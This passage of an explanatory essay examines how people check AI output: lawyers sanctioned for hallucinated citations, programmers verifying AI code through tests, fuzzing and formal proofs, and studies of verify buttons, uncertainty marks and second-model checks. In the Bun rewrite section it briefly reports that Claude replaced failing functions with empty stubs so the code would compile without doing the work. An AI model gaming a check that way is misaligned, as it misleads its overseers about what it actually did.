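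The High Court of England and Wales was stricter in its June 2025 ruling in *Ayinde*, which dealt with two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or received it from someone else. It said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps. It also listed the possible penalties, from a public rebuke to contempt of court, and referred both lawyers to their regulators.

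Some American courts now require filers to do more than sign their filings. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes *An v. Archblock*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered the party that had filed a faulty motion to certify its use of generative AI. UNC Law Library also mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". A hurried lawyer could read that wording as requiring only the two easiest checks, that the case exists and that the quotation is accurate.

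### Two firms with written policies

The manual at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, required lawyers to check "all answers, case citations, and other information" they received from an AI program, not just the important ones. Before they could use the tools, lawyers had to complete two training modules, which taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything".

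On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in a New York bankruptcy court. Nine days later, the firm admitted in a letter to the judge (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy when they prepared the motion. The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing legal citations, but the reviewers missed both the AI's errors and others that lawyers or staff had apparently made.

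Legal Cheek reported that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors and told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

Sullivan & Cromwell's list of corrections covers 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many corrections change only a page number or a date, but others replace invented quotations attributed to real cases. For example, the motion quoted a court as finding that the defendants' conduct "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version quotes the court's concern that a company "may move or conceal assets". The meaning is similar, so a reviewer who knew the case but did not open it could easily have missed the false quotation.

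The firm did not mark which errors came from AI. It also found clerical errors, which it believes were unrelated to AI, in other filings from the same matter. Lawyers made citation mistakes long before chatbots existed, so some of the 21 paragraphs would probably have needed correcting even without AI.

The Delaware brief that cited *Perconti* shows more clearly who was meant to check. Richards, Layton & Finger, a firm in Wilmington, filed it in a dispute over legal fees. Five days later, the opposing lawyers pointed out invented quotations and statements of law. The lawyer who had signed the brief admitted the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the text, and blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. He filed a corrected brief, but it only removed the quotation marks from the false statements. A day later he insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his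 arguments, but *Perconti*, though real, did not support the argument.

The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, described these events in an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). She held that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check, whether to a paralegal or an AI program. She also required the lawyer to explain who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether he had read the cited decisions before filing the correction.

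Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* gives the answers in its account of her final ruling of 13 November. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was testing a version of Perplexity that the firm had not approved for general use. He gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, and filed the brief without checking the cases himself. Since July 2025 the firm's policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training.

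The court fined the lawyer $2,500, which he had to pay himself, and spared the firm because of its policy and training. It did not require him to take a course because he had already completed several and led the firm's training.

These lawyers missed the errors even though their firms had warned them about hallucinations. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Dividing the work also has a weakness, because each person can assume that someone else will read the case. But both filings became known because the checks failed. Large firms file many documents, and the same policies may have stopped other invented citations that never became public.

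A reviewer may also get the document too late to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility.

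### What the case count leaves out

Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves in court, and Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software. American court records are easier to search, so the country's share of all cases, including those not in the database, may be smaller.

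With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses errors that nobody noticed and bad advice that never reached a court. It also can't show how many people checked their citations properly, because judges don't write decisions about correct citations.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *N* be the number of filings prepared with AI, *h* the share in which the AI invents something, *k* the share of those that someone corrects before filing, and *s* the share of the remaining ones that end up in a court decision. The number of cases in the database is then

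C = N × h × (1 − k) × s.

We know only *C*, which was 1,273 for the first three quarters of 2026. Suppose the AI invents something in 5% of filings, and one in ten of the faulty filings that go uncorrected leads to a decision. Then people corrected only about 15% of the faulty filings if they prepared 300,000 filings with AI, but about 75% if they prepared a million. So we can't tell from *C* alone whether carelessness is widespread or checking is fairly good.

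For the same reason, the rapid growth in cases in 2025 does not show that lawyers became more careless. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and by May 2026 it was growing by about five cases a day (Fortune, 2026). But AI use was growing too. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

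The count has since started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which means a lower *h*, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The count fell 19% from the first quarter to the third, and a 19% drop in *h* would produce that fall even if nobody checked more.

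Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the database now has 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. It held only 690 in mid-December 2025. At five a day, the last two weeks of that year would account for only about 75 of the additional 254, so Charlotin probably found most of the others late. The third quarter of 2026 would need only 23% more cases to match the first quarter's present figure, although that figure may grow as well.

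There is no sign that cases are falling in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of confirmed and suspected British cases, which stood at 76 in early September (Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 eight weeks later (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). These numbers are small, and a few of the cases may turn out not to involve AI.

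### Whether penalties have changed behaviour

Publicity about *Mata* did not stop other lawyers from making similar mistakes, though many people had expected them to learn from the case. It may still have made the problem smaller than it would otherwise have been. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against such mistakes, and he calls that hope naive.

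Some lawyers have cited fake cases again after a court or an opponent caught them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent promised that it would not happen again, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. These lawyers knew that someone was watching, so ignorance of the risk can't explain what they did. But such stories make the news because they are extreme, so they are weak evidence about the typical lawyer.

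The penalties vary widely. In August 2026, a federal judge declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, but warned that further mistakes in the case might bring sanctions (Choe-Groves, 2026). Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In New York, a judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

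A fine of the usual size gives a lawyer little financial reason to read every cited case. Suppose one AI-drafted brief in fifty contains something the AI made up, and courts fine the lawyer $2,500 every time. Skipping the check then costs an average of $50 per brief, which is less than most American lawyers charge for fifteen minutes. Lawyers probably worry more about damaging their reputation, losing a client or being referred to a regulator. For a lawyer at a well-known firm, an apology that newspapers report around the world may do far more harm than any of these fines.

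The chance of getting caught may matter more than the size of the penalty. A March 2026 paper described by Axios found that service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Lawyers face an opponent who gains by finding their mistakes, as both the Sullivan & Cromwell motion and the Delaware brief show. An opponent who is also careless gives less protection. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which a judge removed the lawyers on both sides after finding that both had used AI to argue.

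Penalties have probably made some lawyers more careful. A 20-cent bonus with feedback made people more careful in the puzzle experiments, and lawyers have far more at stake. But the court figures can't confirm this, because the models improved while the penalties were accumulating. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings and compare courts that require lawyers to certify their checks with courts that don't.

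Penalties may also do most to encourage the easiest check. A lawyer who wants to avoid the embarrassment of *Mata* can run every citation through a lookup tool and stop there. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer still has to read the decision to catch those errors.

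## Programmers: checking by running tests instead of reading

Programmers can check code by running it to see what it does, whereas a lawyer has to read a court decision to find out whether it supports an argument. A computer can repeat the programmer's check thousands of times for almost nothing, so programmers can use far more AI output than they could read.

### A function that passes its tests

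Suppose a British pharmacy wants its website to refuse to sell aspirin to anyone under 16, because the drug can harm children. A programmer asks a chatbot for a function, a small reusable piece of code, that works out a customer's age. The chatbot replies with two lines:

```python
def age(born, today):
    return today.year - born.year
```

A *test* runs code on an input whose correct result someone already knows, and reports whether the code's output differs from that result. The programmer writes two tests, which check that on 5 December 2026 the function returns 66 for someone born on 1 March 1960 and 25 for someone born on 30 June 2001. The function passes both, but it is wrong because it ignores the day and the month. It returns 16 for a boy born on 20 December 2010, who is still 15, so the website sells him the aspirin.

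Whether a test catches this depends on the dates. On 5 December only 26 days of the year remain, so one random birthday would expose the error about 7% of the time, and two would about 14% of the time. On 5 January, one random birthday would almost always expose it. So *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error, can be very low or very high for the same function. If the chatbot also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in them and give 16 as the boy's correct age.

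In a *code review*, someone other than the author reads the code before it becomes part of the project. A reviewer who thinks about birthdays would quickly spot this mistake in two lines of code, but might well miss it in two thousand.

A *machine-checked proof* shows that a property holds for every possible input, in steps precise enough for a computer to check. Programmers call this formal verification. Someone must first write down the property, known as the *specification*. If the specification here were "the result is the difference between the two years", the proof would succeed, but the boy would still get aspirin.

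### What developers report

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers more than 1,100 professional developers. Although 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, only 48% always verify it before they commit it (save it to the project's shared record). That is still higher than the 17.4% of ordinary AI users who told Clear Spark Digital that they always verify. Some developers may count running the tests as verification, while others count only reading the code.

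A developer can reasonably distrust a short script and still run it unchecked if a mistake would waste only a few minutes. The gap between distrust and checking is therefore not always the "critical disconnect" that DIGIT, a technology news site, calls it.

Sonar found that 38% of developers consider AI code more work to review than a colleague's. DIGIT reports that "toil", such as reviewing and debugging AI output, takes up 24% of the working week, or almost ten hours out of forty. Toil seems to include other chores, so developers probably spend less time than that reviewing AI code. The 24% figure is also the developers' own estimate rather than a measurement.

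Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that scans code for faults, and in a chapter of its report calls it "the essential verification layer for AI code". The company says SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI code. Firms that pay for such a tool may also be more careful in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the tool prevents outages.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has a different interest, because chatbots compete with it. Its 2025 survey drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries in May and June, according to ADTmag (2026). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. The share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use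 Rises* (2025) adds that the share who actively distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%.

Developers may be checking more, but falling trust does not show that they are. The answers also predate the much stronger models of 2026. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow ran the survey again in 2026 but reworded its question about AI use, so the new figures on use are not directly comparable with the old ones. It also warns that the respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

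### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once and accepting the result after 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

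The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading it all at 300 lines an hour, forty hours a week, would take about 84 weeks. Sumner compared a good deal of the code with the original himself, but he relied mainly on other checks.

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite. On one Linux system, the tests compared a result with the expected one about 1.39 million times. Sumner accepted the rewrite only when it passed every test on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were running. The suite was an independent check because people had built it for the old version, in a language that worked with either version, so a mistake in Claude's translation could not also alter the expected results.

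At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change to the code. They did not see the author's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught, for example, code that looked fine but would have released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. Because the reviewers were the same model as the author, they may have missed some of the same mistakes.

Claude also found a way to pass one check without doing the work. Sumner had asked it to get every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions for the reviewers.

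By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. The team has fixed all 19, although more may have appeared since July.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One line of the original added a file to a list inside an *assertion*, a statement that stops the program if something is not as expected. Claude's Rust code used an assertion that runs only in the developers' debugging version, not in the one users receive. In the users' version, the file was never added to the list, so a feature that refreshes web pages during development sometimes broke. A reviewer comparing the two lines would have seen nearly identical text, and a test on the debugging version would have passed.

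In another case, Claude left in a temporary number that lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test had used that many files.

However, the new version fixes 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig release. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the rewrite had shipped but doesn't show how many faults remain. The team has also set up a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds in huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

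The rewrite used about $165,000 worth of AI at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. A year may be too short, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take two years or more. But few projects have tests like Bun's. A new program has no older version to match, so someone has to decide the correct result for each test.

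### Proofs that cover every input

An input of ten bytes, about the length of a short word, has more than 10²⁴ possible values. That is too many to test individually, but a proof can cover them all.

As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, AI-written proofs have an unusual advantage over other AI output because a small program called a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. If the AI makes something up, it just has to try again. Checkers can have faults too, and Lean, a popular checker, has had at least one. Still, a fault in a small program that many experts study is much less worrying than one somewhere in a million new lines of code.

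Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and the team turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that a test program would finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. It succeeded for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.

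The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker Rocq checks them automatically. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and patched hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat. These errors are some of the best evidence of how much heavy automatic testing can miss.

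The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most laptops and phones use other processors. The proofs don't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when a program loads other code as it runs, or when the hardware malfunctions. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof covers only the patched version, and people may still be using the unpatched one.

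Even within those conditions, a program that never crashes can give wrong answers. The pharmacy's age function would pass a proof of this kind, because subtracting one year from another doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

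A proof can also show that a program's answers are correct, if someone writes down what "correct" means. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, along with a proof that it matches a formal description of how the standard version, CPython, behaves. OpenNET reports that the team then compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known unusual cases. These tests were worth running even after the proof, because the formal description might not have matched CPython.

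### Who checks the specification

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for the proof checker Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. The proofs in those files may be valid, but they prove something else. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean mathematics blog, therefore recommends running some tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code. It adds that nobody had yet run them systematically on many of OpenAI's files.

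Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, but it still needs a person who understands the subject. When the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise a paper, its staff had to check by hand that the definitions and theorem statements matched the paper's meaning. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* identifies this as the main human bottleneck, ahead of the proofs. Most of the time went into revising Claude's definitions until people could read them easily.

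Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach a similar conclusion about software in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to describe some code formally and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that finding them doesn't establish that the rest of the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, benefits from this view because it sells help with specifications, but the OpenAI files support the view. Wayne (2026) adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some properties cannot even be expressed in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems should behave.

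People who rely on a "verified" product also have to know which parts the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a sharply critical account, describes a formally verified encryption library that gave wrong results because of a bug in a layer beneath it. Gunton's *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) explains that the proofs about another cryptographic system had established strong security properties for certain parts of it.

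No proof checker can decide whether a set of tests is sufficient for what users need. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests a partial remedy in which an AI agent writes down why it thinks the tests are enough and which files it looked at. If any of those files changes, an automatic check fails until the agent reconsiders, and other agents can review the reasoning later. The automatic check can't evaluate the reasoning, so a confident but mistaken explanation could go unnoticed for some time.

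For the pharmacy, the most useful check is what happens the day before a customer turns 16. Once someone has thought of that case and written a test for it, the computer can run the test in a fraction of a second every time an AI rewrites the function.

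## When checking is made easier: search buttons, uncertainty marks and second opinions from AI

A computer can't test the answers to most questions people ask chatbots, so designers have tried to make other checks easier. A search button beside the answer lowers *c*, the time and effort of a check. Marking doubtful sentences helps the reader estimate *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong. Asking a second chatbot takes perhaps a minute, but *d*, the chance that doing so reveals an error, depends on whether the two chatbots make the same mistakes.

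### A search button under every answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People could check them in most of the ways they can at home. A button under the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, without an AI summary, and people could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

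On a typical question, about 55% of people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool. Most people either opened such pages for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63), and only 54 did so for some. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. More people therefore saw themselves as selective than behaved that way, but all six questions were hard, so a selective person could reasonably have checked every one.

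People were no more likely to open an ordinary web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened one somewhat more often when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, but the best predictor was how much they trusted chatbots in general. The researchers treat this as trust people already had before the study. However, people completed the trust questionnaire after the questions, so some may have reported low trust because a search had just exposed a wrong answer.

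Only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited came from the chatbot's own links, even though the researchers had made sure that every link in the prepared answers worked. The search button was probably just as convenient, and it didn't depend on the chatbot's choice of sources.

People probably check less than this in everyday life. The participants earned £12.50 an hour, plus an accuracy bonus of £0.10 per question, and had a search button in front of them. They also knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey left after reading about the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual. But some participants may have searched in a separate window to avoid the tracking, and those searches would be missing from the record.

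### Why extra searching did not raise scores

People who opened more ordinary web pages did not get more questions right, and individuals did no better on questions where they opened more pages than usual.

This is weaker evidence against searching than it seems, because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results mislead. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname, but the chatbot answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a territory of France. For each question, the researchers planted the most common misleading answer from the search results in the chatbot's response. Someone who opened one page to confirm that answer could easily find the same mistake. A lawyer who searches for an invented court case has a much better chance of catching the error, because no court record of the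 case exists.

People may also open more pages when they struggle with a question, which would hide any benefit from searching. The researchers suggest that many people stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. That is plausible, but the extension recorded only which pages people had open, not what they read.

The researchers cite earlier experiments with mixed results on whether searching the web helps. When people answered medical questions with an AI's help, those who searched the web agreed with it less blindly and got more answers right, though people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it. But in five experiments on false news, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

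Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong and hurt them when it was right, and it slightly lowered their scores overall.

### Friendly chatbots and a verify button

For about half of the participants, the researchers had the chatbot's answers rewritten in a warmer style without changing the facts. Each answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

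The odds that a person agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Warmth did not change how often people checked, and only seven people mentioned it when they explained their decisions. The researchers stress that the effect on agreement was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so a warm tone probably makes people agree more in general. The warm tone had no clear effect on people's scores, perhaps partly because each question had four options, and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

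In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a conversational style together with a tool for checking. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

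*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news release (McVerry, 2026), describes a study in which some participants could not verify a chatbot's answer and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. Others had a verification button, which some had to click before continuing and others could ignore. Nearly half of those who had the choice verified the information. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the icon alone did not make people more sceptical.

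A rate of nearly one in two is far above the roughly 1% of visits in which people click a source in Google's AI summaries. The button was much easier to use than a list of links, but the participants also believed they were testing a new product, which encourages people to check. Those who clicked by choice may have been more sceptical from the start. If so, comparing them with everyone else exaggerates the button's effect.

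The chatbot was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or just makes them doubt every answer.

### Marks that show where an answer may be wrong

If a chatbot marked its doubtful statements, people could check those and leave the rest. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried this with 192 Americans, nearly all of them university graduates and none in a medical job. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. They could open links in the AI's answer or search Google in a panel on the same page.

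A quarter of the participants saw the answer without any marks. Another quarter saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and the last group saw words shaded in red, with deeper shades where the model was less certain.

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without shading. Someone who sees a few words shaded red may assume the others have been confirmed.

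The diagram reduced checking. People who had it opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may use such a diagram instead of looking elsewhere.

The figures can also be read more favourably. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 15.7% of those it got right. People without marks searched about equally often in both cases. Most of the drop in searching therefore seems to have been on right answers, where a good mark should save effort.

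Even so, the better-aimed searches did not produce more right answers. People got 65.7% of the questions right without marks, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single score, and these differences could be due to chance. The marks did not save time either. One participant reported checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. On hard medical questions, knowing which answer to check doesn't help much if the person can't judge the search results.

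The scores may also have been poor. The researchers deliberately left the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty largely unadjusted, because current products would show something similar. Such estimates are often overconfident, and better ones might help more. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...". A more impersonal phrase worked less well.

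People also disagree about what a confidence mark means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took "85%" to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One person assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that."

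The same researchers' experiment with screenshots of chatbot answers shows that signs of confidence can influence people even when they carry no information about accuracy. Most participants saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of answers 3.77 out of 5 when the sign was high and 3.62 when it was low. That gap is as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

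Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of confidence mark no longer affected their trust. This is unsurprising, because a mark is of little use to someone who already has the correct answer. An experiment with screenshots can't show whether marks lead people to check the right things, which is the more important question.

Only 39 of the 1,000 respondents in the same team's survey said they never verify answers, and only 14 said they always do. Comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways of checking, although about a third of the users in F-Secure's survey had asked AI to fact-check AI at some point.

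### What a second AI can catch

Two AIs that each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong will both be wrong on 0.25% of them if their errors are independent, and on 5% if they always get the same questions wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two error rates and *ρ* the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The chance that both AIs are wrong is

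p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two error rates of 5%, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation among 15 models from nine companies, including some of the strongest available in June. The correlation averaged 0.46 on a mixed set of general-knowledge, science and maths questions, and 0.38 on a harder set. On the mixed set, it was higher between models from the same company (0.53).

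The table applies these correlations to 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which each AI makes 50 errors.

| Correlation between errors | Questions both get wrong | Share of the first AI's errors that the second reveals | Error rate when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 0.38 (harder questions) | 21 | 59% | 2.2% |
| 0.46 (mixed questions) | 24 | 51% | 2.6% |
| 0.53 (mixed questions, same company) | 28 | 45% | 2.9% |
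| 1 (identical) | 50 | 0% | 5% |

Given the correlation for mixed questions, a second AI reveals about half of the first one's errors. When the two agree, the chance of an error falls from 5% to 2.6%. If their errors were independent, it would fall to 0.3%. These figures are only illustrative, because the models in Chen's tests had error rates above 5% and the correlation may differ for everyday questions.

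Common advice is to choose a second AI from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested a version of this advice on 15 publicly downloadable models from five families. Their technique reads a model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another version of the technique it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

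Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families. The formula shows why two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent, and why replacing an accurate second model with a more different but less accurate one can make shared errors more common.

### The same wrong answer

The table assumes yes-or-no questions, where two AIs that are both wrong must give the same answer. On other questions they may give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would alert the user.

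*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models tended to match more often, even when they came from different companies.

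The overlap can be even larger in a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This suggests that they often chose a wrong option because it looked plausible, as people do when they answer ten cents in the bat and ball puzzle.

In the example with a correlation of 0.46, both AIs were wrong on 24 questions. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 15 errors would go unnoticed, and the second AI would reveal 71% of the first one's errors. If they gave the same wrong answer on 87%, the second AI would reveal 58%.

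Adding more AIs helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Chen also gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 companies. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), which would almost never happen if 67 reasonably good models made independent errors. The true figure may be a little lower, because a faulty answer key would make all the models appear wrong.

A user who followed the majority vote of 15 models in the Colombian test would have got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen similarly found that combining models rarely beats the best one.

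Disagreement among models is more informative than a vote. All 15 models failed on only 1.6% of the Colombian questions, while the best model failed on 9.5%, so at least one other model contradicted it on about five in six of its errors. But with 15 models, at least one will also contradict many right answers.

### Asking the same AI again

Asking a model the same question again won't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected by putting each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and those consistent answers were wrong in 48% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of cases overall, so consistency was a very poor guide to whether it was right.

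GPT-4.1 is now an old model. In a smaller test of 48 questions, Ding got mixed results with newer ones. Consistent answers from Claude Opus 4.7 were wrong 36% of the time, only slightly less often than its answers overall (42%). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 20% and 37%, so repeating the question gave useful evidence.

A better way to ask again is to reverse the question. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and the user can see this without knowing the answer. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The method can't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

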